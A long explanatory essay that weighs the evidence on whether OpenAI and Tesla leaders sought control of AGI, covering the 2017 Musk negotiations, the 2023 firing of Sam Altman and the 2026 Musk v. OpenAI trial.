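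Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman about his motives without asserting what they were, and the only act they accused him of was giving different reasons at different times. OpenAI's account of the email quotes the warnings to Musk but does not mention the questions to Altman, who was running the company when it published the account. The full text of the email, which follows the account, includes those questions. The email also credits Altman with acting as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when Sutskever and Brockman were ready to ignore the issue.

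They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the issue of control because their own equity seemed good enough. Brockman's journal supports this. In August he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?"

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. "This is the final straw." He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He did not answer the point about control. Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but in that message he did not answer the questions about his motives.

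The email is about the best evidence a warning from colleagues can provide. Its writers sent it to the people they were accusing, years before any lawsuit and just after spending weeks bargaining with Musk. They had a personal interest, since a company without him would leave them more of the shares and power. But in the email they also offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that was what it took to work with him.

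Unlike most warnings in these cases, this one had an effect, and Musk never got the control he wanted. Sutskever and Brockman could stop him because he needed their agreement and they had not yet given it. A month later, they might have been two minority directors without the power to stop him. Opposing him had a financial cost. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding during the negotiations, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

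### Musk's side of the argument

Musk had believed for some time that Google was winning. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding rose every year and would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". By January 2018 he considered OpenAI to be "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Someone who holds this view is choosing between his own control and that of a rival he trusts less, and sees a divided board that takes months to decide anything as a danger in itself. His co-founders also feared DeepMind, so they could hardly call his fear a pretext. But anyone who wants to control AGI and can name a rival can make the same argument, and Hassabis could presumably have made it about Musk.

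Musk was also OpenAI's main funder, contributing $38 million in its early years. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. He said that other donors listed on the website had not contributed, and that he had thought he would be "one piece" of the funding. His contributions were gifts to a charity, so they earned him no shares, whereas an investor who supplies most of a company's capital normally gets most of its shares. They also amounted to less than half a percent of the $10 billion that the founders thought they would eventually need.

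That sum is the best reason to believe what Musk said about dilution. A company that had to raise billions would have sold shares to other investors, and his majority would probably have shrunk with each sale. In his email about the board, he said his share of the votes would shrink too. He may therefore have seen his control as the ordinary first stage of a start-up, when someone has to be in charge. Sutskever and Brockman did not deny that he intended to give up control, but they doubted that he would still do so once AGI was close. No document from 2017 can settle whether he would have.

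Musk also had grounds for distrusting Brockman and Sutskever. In early October, Zilis told them that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. They never accepted. On 6 November, Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. In the same entry, he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him". OpenAI says that nobody lied to Musk, because nobody falsely claimed to have accepted his terms. It also says that it considered removing him from the board but decided against it on moral grounds.

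Musk's last proposal was to merge OpenAI into Tesla. The team did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces the whole dispute to this struggle for control, which ended with Altman as chief executive.

### Joshua Achiam's question

Musk explained his departure to nearly all of OpenAI's staff, 50 or 60 people, at a meeting on 20 February. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern the previous September and now worked on safety, described the meeting in court eight years later. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that Musk said Tesla would speed up its AI work and recruit the same engineers as OpenAI, which created a conflict of interest. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress toward overtaking DeepMind and wanted to work separately so he could move faster.

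Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race. Achiam told him that racing to AGI was an "unsafe proposition" because so little was known about it. Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass". The American Bazaar (2026) reports from the same testimony that Musk wanted to move fast because he feared another company could reach AGI first and misuse it.

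Musk testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" but denied calling anyone a jackass, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Achiam insisted that the remark was not friendly. At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey on it and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Lopatto writes that Dario Amodei, now the head of the rival company Anthropic, presented it.

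The golden donkey is an unusual but fairly good record from the time, because Achiam's colleagues had watched the exchange and had no lawsuit to win in 2018. It shows that the word came up and that they thought he had stood up to Musk. Achiam's own testimony needs more caution, because he admitted to holding OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million.

Brockman gave the jury a fuller version of Musk's reasoning. He said Musk had told staff there was "no purpose" if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not" (TechCentral.ie, *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial*, 2026). Brockman took this to mean that Musk would pursue AI at Tesla without regard for safety. It could also mean that caution is useless when only the cautious practise it, which is a common argument in the field and not obviously unreasonable. In either case, Achiam was objecting to how fast Musk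 wanted to go and did not say that Musk wanted to rule anyone.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, a year after starting his own AI company, xAI. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and a jury of nine. Musk claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a source of private wealth, and that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had helped. He wanted them to hand over as much as $134 billion, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo earlier transactions where necessary. Shortly before the trial he said that the money should go to OpenAI's charity and that he wanted none of it himself.

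Musk's own ambitions came up at the trial because OpenAI argued that he had left after failing to win majority control and was now suing as a competitor, though the jury did not have to judge those ambitions. The 2017 talks were also useful to OpenAI because, if Musk had spent that summer planning a for-profit company, he could hardly say that he learned of the idea much later.

Musk, Altman and Brockman testified. TweakTown's *Elon Musk loses OpenAI trial* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, among the other witnesses. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, which had long been an issue at OpenAI.

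Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control, and that "I actually thought he was going to hit me". Brockman was a defendant, and under questioning he agreed that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the $29 billion beyond the $1 billion he had once hoped for, which he had not. With that much at stake, Brockman has a strong reason to remember Musk as a would-be autocrat, though on the main point his testimony matches what he and Sutskever wrote at the time.

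Musk had his own interest in the case because he runs a competitor that would gain if the court broke up OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's lawyers told the judge that Brockman had suggested days before the trial that both sides drop their claims, and that Musk had texted back that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the text from the jury because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

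Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Musk's expert witnesses, testified that the money to be made from AGI pushes companies to race and to treat safety as secondary. When asked about Tesla on cross-examination, he said he did not know whether it was developing AGI, but that if it was, the same incentives would apply to Musk.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before 2021 and so fell outside the legal time limit. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) quotes her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

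The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also left open the claim against Microsoft, as well as OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. So the verdict neither vindicates Altman and Brockman nor confirms what they said about Musk. Even a verdict on every claim would not have settled whether Musk would have given up control of AGI, because no claim depended on it.

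Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as writing of the alleged theft of the charity, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" According to Fortune, the judge's comments suggested the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed since May.

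### The "robot army"

Eight years after the OpenAI negotiations, Musk was asking for voting power at Tesla. The company was planning to build large numbers of its humanoid robot, Optimus, and its board had proposed a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion in shares. On an earnings call in October 2025, he told investors that he would not feel comfortable building "that robot army" without "at least a strong influence". He wanted a stake of at least 20 percent, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. He also called two firms that had advised shareholders to reject the package "corporate terrorists".

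As the same call was ending, Musk interrupted his finance chief to say that he wanted enough votes to sway the company, but not so many that nobody could fire him "if I go insane". Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) has the full sentence, which many people leave out when they quote the words "robot army".

"Army" here seems to mean a very large number of robots. Musk's stated plans for Optimus are chores, factory work and health care, and he did not mention using it as a weapon in these remarks. Still, his words are better evidence of what he wants than Levandowski's texts about taking over the world, because he said them to investors on a recorded call to explain why he was asking for something specific. He may fear that someone worse could take over Tesla once it has millions of robots, just as he feared Hassabis in 2017. He may also have been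 bargaining, by hinting that he would not build the product Tesla's share price depends on unless he got his shares. The 25 percent he wanted at Tesla was also the least he would accept on OpenAI's mature board.

Shareholders approved the package in November 2025. It consists of about 423.7 million restricted shares in 12 blocks, which Musk earns only if Tesla reaches set targets for its market value and operations. Tesla valued his 2025 awards at about $158 billion for accounting purposes, but reported in May 2026 that he had earned none of the blocks, according to Prokerala's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026).

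A merger of Tesla and SpaceX could give Musk far more votes without requiring him to meet any targets. In October 2026, each company's board formed a special committee to explore a merger. Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, pointed out that it would dilute every shareholder's holding except Musk's. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, put his share of the votes afterwards at 56 percent.

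The estimate that Musk would hold 56 percent of the votes after a merger is hard to reconcile with what he said on the call about being fireable if he went insane. He could outvote all the other shareholders combined, and directors who tried to fire him could expect to lose their seats. The estimate depends on terms that nobody has agreed to, and the companies could write protections into the deal. But if Musk meant what he said, a merger would be the time to put it in writing, much as Sutskever and Brockman wanted a different structure before they signed.

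Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December 2026 but had no chance to vote on any of this. They re-elected Musk to the board for three years and approved executive pay for 2025 in a non-binding vote, according to *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Robyn Denholm, who chairs both Tesla's board and its merger committee, said Tesla and SpaceX had made some progress but had no agreement and might never reach one. Holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve any deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

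People are already arguing about who should control Tesla's robots, but the robots are still some way from ready. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that, in October 2026, Musk said Tesla lacked the data to train Optimus and would need 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in an "Optimus Academy". At the December meeting he predicted a "very useful robot", made at scale, by about the last quarter of 2027, and eventually at least one in every American home. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* quotes robotics executives who think the human shape is a mistake. One of them, RJ Scaringe of the carmaker Rivian, says legs are unnecessary in a factory, though he also chairs a company that makes factory robots without them. Musk has missed enough deadlines that this one is unreliable, but a delay of a few years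 would not change who has the votes when the robots arrive.

### Whether Tesla or xAI staff have objected

Coverage of the call, the pay votes and the merger includes no objection from a Tesla or xAI employee to Musk's wish for influence over the robots. As with Levandowski, this is weak evidence of what the staff think, because financial reporters were writing about shareholders and had little reason to interview the people who build Optimus. Musk's employees may also remember that in 2022 SpaceX fired people who circulated an open letter about his behaviour.

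Whistleblowers usually reveal something hidden, but Musk announced this aim publicly, so an engineer who objected to it could add little by repeating it. She might know things that investors do not, such as who at Tesla can send a command to every Optimus at once, and whether anyone else has to approve it. That can't be determined from Musk's percentage of the votes, but a shareholder could have asked him about it on the same call.

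## Sam Altman and the memos to OpenAI's board

In 2017, the year Musk and his co-founders argued over who would control AGI, OpenAI's executives discussed getting governments to bid against one another for it. The story became widely known in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, they reported that Brockman had proposed enriching OpenAI by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. People at the company called this the "countries plan".

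Brockman was responding to Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, who had presented ways to avoid an arms race. Jack Clark, then the policy director, described the aim as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting in its own interest, whatever the others do, but they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. No government would need to fund OpenAI if none of the others did, but each would worry that a rival was about to, so the plan, in Clark's words, "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

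Hedley was aghast. As he saw it, his colleagues were discussing whether to sell perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented to Vladimir Putin. A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting thought it was "completely fucking insane". Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor. Later that month, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes Hedley's explanation that Altman "would lose staff". Hedley felt that this always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers.

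OpenAI says its staff only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations, and it calls any stronger description "ridiculous". Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments.

Hedley and Clark both gave their names, and Farrow and Marantz say they reviewed documents from the time, though readers cannot inspect these. Clark now works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. However, Al-Sibai had reported a version of the story before the investigation, in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. It came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who had heard it "from multiple people". He had no first-hand knowledge, and his sources may have been the same people who later talked to The New Yorker.

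The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the idea was. Brainstorming produces many bad ideas, and the person who suggests one may not have meant it as a plan. But executives do not usually take an idle thought to a donor. Even if Hedley is right about everything, Brockman wanted money for OpenAI, and someone who hoped to rule the world with AGI would be unlikely to start by offering it to Russia.

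Altman also used foreign rivalry to raise money. In the summer of 2017, he told US intelligence officials that China had an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" under way and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." An official who looked into it found no sign that the project existed. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

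The employees who objected to the countries plan stopped it by threatening to resign, without having to prove anything about anyone's motives. OpenAI had about 55 staff that July, so a few resignations would have hurt the company.

### Amodei's notes

Dario Amodei, who had hired Hedley, kept private notes on Altman and Brockman for years. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow says he obtained more than 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's. The colleague was Amodei, and the pages include emails and memos as well as his notes.

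The most specific complaint concerns a promise in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI pledged that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In the spring of 2019, OpenAI was negotiating a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and Amodei, who led the safety team, gave Altman a ranked list of demands with this promise at the top. Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

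Reading the contract is enough to establish whether it contained the provision, but not whether Altman lied or had lost track of what was in the draft. Chief executives do not read every clause, but Amodei had told him this one mattered most.

Months later, according to the notes, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying this. A person briefed on the meeting said that Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman says he remembers accusing them only of "political behavior".

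Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". His bluntest note about motives, however, is about Brockman. Amodei recalled asking him about his priorities and being told that he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this. The published entries from his journal support the claim that he wanted money, but not the claim that he wanted power.

Amodei wrote these notes before he had a rival company to promote, so they are better evidence than anything he might say about Altman today. But he was not a neutral observer. Sutskever later wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. The notes were also private, so they did not serve as a warning at the time. Amodei complained to Altman without success, then left in 2020 to found Anthropic with Daniela and several colleagues.

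### How Sutskever compiled his memos

Sutskever stayed, and by the autumn of 2023 he wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He explained how he went about it in sworn testimony on 1 October 2025, during Musk's lawsuit. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a reader posted on LessWrong, covers only part of that day's testimony but includes most of what he said about the memos.

Sutskever first talked to the three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who founded the website Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy expert, and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a memo and sent it to all three.

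Published accounts give different lengths for the document. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives 52 pages, while IBTimes UK gives roughly 70. Both are probably right. The 52 pages are the memo about Altman, and the higher figure also includes a similar memo Sutskever wrote about Brockman. The Brockman memo would then be about 18 pages long, but its length is not public.

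Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied most and perhaps all of the screenshots. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and a written review of Altman's performance that Murati had given him. According to Farrow and Marantz, some of the images were photographs taken with a phone, apparently so nothing would show up on company devices.

Sutskever sent the memos as disappearing emails because he worried about leaks. He did not send them to Altman, who was also a director, because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but objected to the word "planning" because removing him had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in 2023.

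An ordinary complaint would have had to go to Altman or to somebody who worked for him. Murati seems to have complained to Altman directly. One part of the memo has the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", so Sutskever, at least, believed that she had criticised Altman in person and suffered retaliation for it. The secrecy made sense for people who feared retaliation, but it also meant that Altman could not correct any mistakes in the memo before the directors acted on it.

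### What the memo accused him of

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. The evidence consisted of many small incidents and varied a lot in quality.

One of the stronger examples concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. Altman had apparently told Murati that the model did not need approval from the company's safety board, and had cited Jason Kwon, its top lawyer. When Murati asked Kwon, he replied in a message that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI says the matter was "not a big deal". Sutskever never spoke to Kwon, and he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. Still, Kwon's message is a record from the time in his own words, and it shows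 that Altman was wrong about Kwon's view, though not that Altman knew he was wrong.

Sutskever knew first-hand of another incident, in which Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run research and have Brockman fired. This seems an odd complaint for a memo about lying. Sutskever said he did not know the exact terms, but thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

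The weakest item was a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Farrow and Marantz later gathered more evidence, including a report that Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham had told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham disputes their account and has said that he and his colleagues did not want Altman to leave, only to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

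OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to the people named in the memo. He mostly had not, because "it didn't occur to me". He had fully believed what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

The directors also had evidence that did not come from Sutskever. In December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning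 it. Neither lapse caused a security crisis, but the directors had been present for both. Toner's discovery is probably the strongest evidence in the case, because she checked Altman's statement against documents. Murati also gave the board her own account directly, and she says all of it was accurate.

### Lying and wanting power

Almost everything in the memo is a concern about Altman's conduct. Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button", but this was a judgement of Altman's fitness for the job and is weak evidence of what he wanted from it.

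Most of the claims about Altman's desire for power come from sources other than the memos. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people who knew Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. They wrote that most of these people believed he had "a relentless will to power". This is the reporters' summary, so readers cannot tell what each person said or how they knew. One unnamed former employee remembered Altman saying that he did not care about money and cared more about power. If he did say it, he might have meant the power to get things built, which is what most people who start companies want. This recollection is slightly better evidence of motive than the engineer's recollection of Levandowski because it reports particular words, but it is still one anonymous person's memory of one remark. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman directly about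 his motives, in the same email in which they warned Musk, and he did not answer the question in his published reply the next day.

Sutskever testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing among the candidates will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. If he is right, replacing Altman would probably have put someone similar in charge.

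Altman's motives are unclear even if he lied as alleged. thezvi, who has no doubt that Altman lies a lot, thinks he says whatever will make each conversation go well. Someone who does that could gain a great deal of power without setting out to. Altman could also be a poor manager who hates arguments.

Dishonesty makes it harder to judge a leader's motives. A board learns what its chief executive intends mostly by asking him and by reading what he chooses to send. If the directors stop believing him, they cannot tell whether his motives are good or bad. OpenAI's directors could therefore decide that they were unable to supervise Altman even if they never determined what he wanted, and this seems to be roughly what happened. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' account of how some directors read the memos: Altman's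 job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted".

### Five days in November

On paper, OpenAI's board was about as good an internal channel as one could imagine for a complaint about a chief executive, because its directors were in an unusually strong legal position. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success. The six directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Unlike a founder who controls his company, Altman had no shares with which to vote them out. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no vote either.

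On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever invited Altman to a video call with the board and read him a short statement saying that he no longer worked for OpenAI. The board also removed Brockman as a director. Following legal advice to say little, it told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". Microsoft learned of the firing moments before it happened. Murati became interim chief executive.

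Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, with friends, lawyers and a crisis-communications adviser. He says he was ready to accept his dismissal until others began to fight it. thezvi thinks the details suggest otherwise, since Altman himself says his phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day.

Over the weekend, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all as he remembered it. He did not know which side had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer drew attention to Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky,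 whose wife is Daniela Amodei. Altman's supporters can reasonably find this suspicious, although the talks came after the dismissal, when executives were telling the directors that the company was about to collapse and the directors badly needed someone to run it.

Most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. At a meeting with the board, executives argued that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity before the company, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI. Altman was back in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

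### Why the dismissal failed

Weak evidence is the simplest explanation, but at most it helps to explain why the directors kept quiet. They could hardly publish a document full of second-hand claims whose main source was the new interim chief executive. The memo's flaws cannot have turned employees against the board, because employees had not seen it. Sutskever does give the explanation some support. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, and he does not know whether they did.

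The directors' silence hurt them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". The investor Reid Hoffman called around looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and "just found nothing". When a board fires someone overnight, people assume he has committed a serious offence, and if they can't find one, they conclude that the board has blundered. The directors' complaint was about an accumulation of small things, which is very hard to explain in a press release.

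Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive was about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. OpenAI's staff could now threaten to resign with a job waiting for them, and could expect a large payment if the threat worked.

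Sutskever and Murati's behaviour is a good test of these explanations. They knew the evidence better than anyone and had supplied much of it. If employees revolted only because the board had told them nothing, these two should not have signed the letter, but both did. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports from the trial that Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. A fuller explanation might have won the directors some time and some allies on the Friday, but it would probably not have been enough by the Monday, because investors and Microsoft had made it possible for the company to carry on without the board.

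Sutskever had also misjudged his colleagues. He said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". In 2017 a handful of employees had ended the countries plan by talking about quitting. Six years later, employees made nearly the same threat on a much larger scale and got Altman reinstated. Staff can threaten to quit to protect a leader as well as to restrain him, and which they choose depends a lot on what they stand to gain or lose.

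### The law firm's review

The departing directors made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. Two new directors oversaw it: Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Altman had been involved in choosing them. In a text to Nadella during the crisis, he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation.

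The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, and OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 in a website post of about 800 words. The post described a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. According to OpenAI, the lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. Altman rejoined the board.

WilmerHale briefed Summers and Taylor orally and wrote no report, so OpenAI had none to publish. Taylor has said that the oral briefing made a formal written report unnecessary. Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators were interested only in "the narrow range of what happened during the board drama". thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". Some of the lawyers involved defend it as independent, careful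 and comprehensive. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

It is therefore hard to tell whether the review was honest, mostly because there is no written report. Uber's investigators wrote down what they found about Levandowski, and a court later made their report public. This review's findings were delivered orally, so there is no document for a court to release. The published conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. A chief executive can mislead his colleagues quite often without doing anything that forces a board to dismiss him, so the review could be sound and Sutskever's memo could still be mostly true.

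### The OpenAI Files and the trial

In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of much of the public evidence about OpenAI's leadership. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a compilation of legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. The collection is useful for finding evidence, but an allegation that appears both there and in an older news story still has only one source.

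The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced better evidence because witnesses testified under oath. In recorded testimony, Murati said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. She accused him of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also said he had "undermined" her.

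Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but that the directors had seen a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". The second comes closest to a claim about power, since a leader who resists oversight wants at least to make decisions without interference, though many chief executives are frustrated by their boards.

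Sutskever testified on 11 May. He confirmed the memo and its main charge, and said that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", such as building safe AGI. Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence. This is slightly inconsistent with his deposition, in which he said he collected the screenshots after a director asked for them, though he may have been keeping track informally before that.

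Sutskever also disclosed that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. The company was heading for a stock market listing, so he had a strong financial reason not to call its chief executive a liar in open court. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. On balance, his interests make his testimony against Altman more believable, although what Murati told him is still second-hand.

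Altman testified the next day. He said he disagreed with the witnesses who had described him as dishonest, and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said there had been "misunderstandings" with the old board and criticised how it had removed him. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether to believe Altman.

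### The case for Altman

Nobody has produced a document in which Altman admits to a lie. After a year and a half of work, Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's papers contained a smoking gun. Most of the incidents have an innocent explanation. Altman told the reporters that he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. He was managing brilliant people who disliked each other, at least one of whom wanted another fired. A manager in that position may well tell each of them something soothing and hope the problem goes away. Altman also says people who accuse him of breaking commitments want a leader who never changes his mind, in a field where the facts change constantly.

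Altman's accusers have interests of their own, since Amodei, Sutskever, Murati and Musk have all started companies that compete with OpenAI. Sue Yoon, a former director, was kinder but possibly more damaging when she said Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but was so caught up in his own sales pitch that he convinced himself it was true. The investor Ron Conway, one of his closest allies, said a "rogue board" had mistreated him and pointed to the company's success. Most of OpenAI's employees demanded his return.

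The complaint about competitors is weaker than it first seems, because Murati and Sutskever assembled their material in 2023, when both still worked at OpenAI and neither had a rival company. The staff letter is also a poor measure of trust, since the people who signed it had so much to gain and some who hesitated received imploring calls from colleagues. The argument that the incidents have innocent explanations is stronger, and probably holds for many of them. It is less convincing for the GPT-4 safety approvals, because Altman was not caught between two feuding colleagues when he told the board about them, though he might have been careless.

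Altman's record on power is mixed. He has said he holds no equity in OpenAI, apart from a small indirect stake he once had through a Y Combinator fund. When he became chief executive, he promised Brockman and Sutskever he would resign if they both asked him to, which Brockman calls "purely altruistic". Directors who later learned of the arrangement were alarmed, because Altman had in effect picked his own private board. In 2023 Sutskever wanted him to go but Brockman did not, so the promise did not require Altman to resign.

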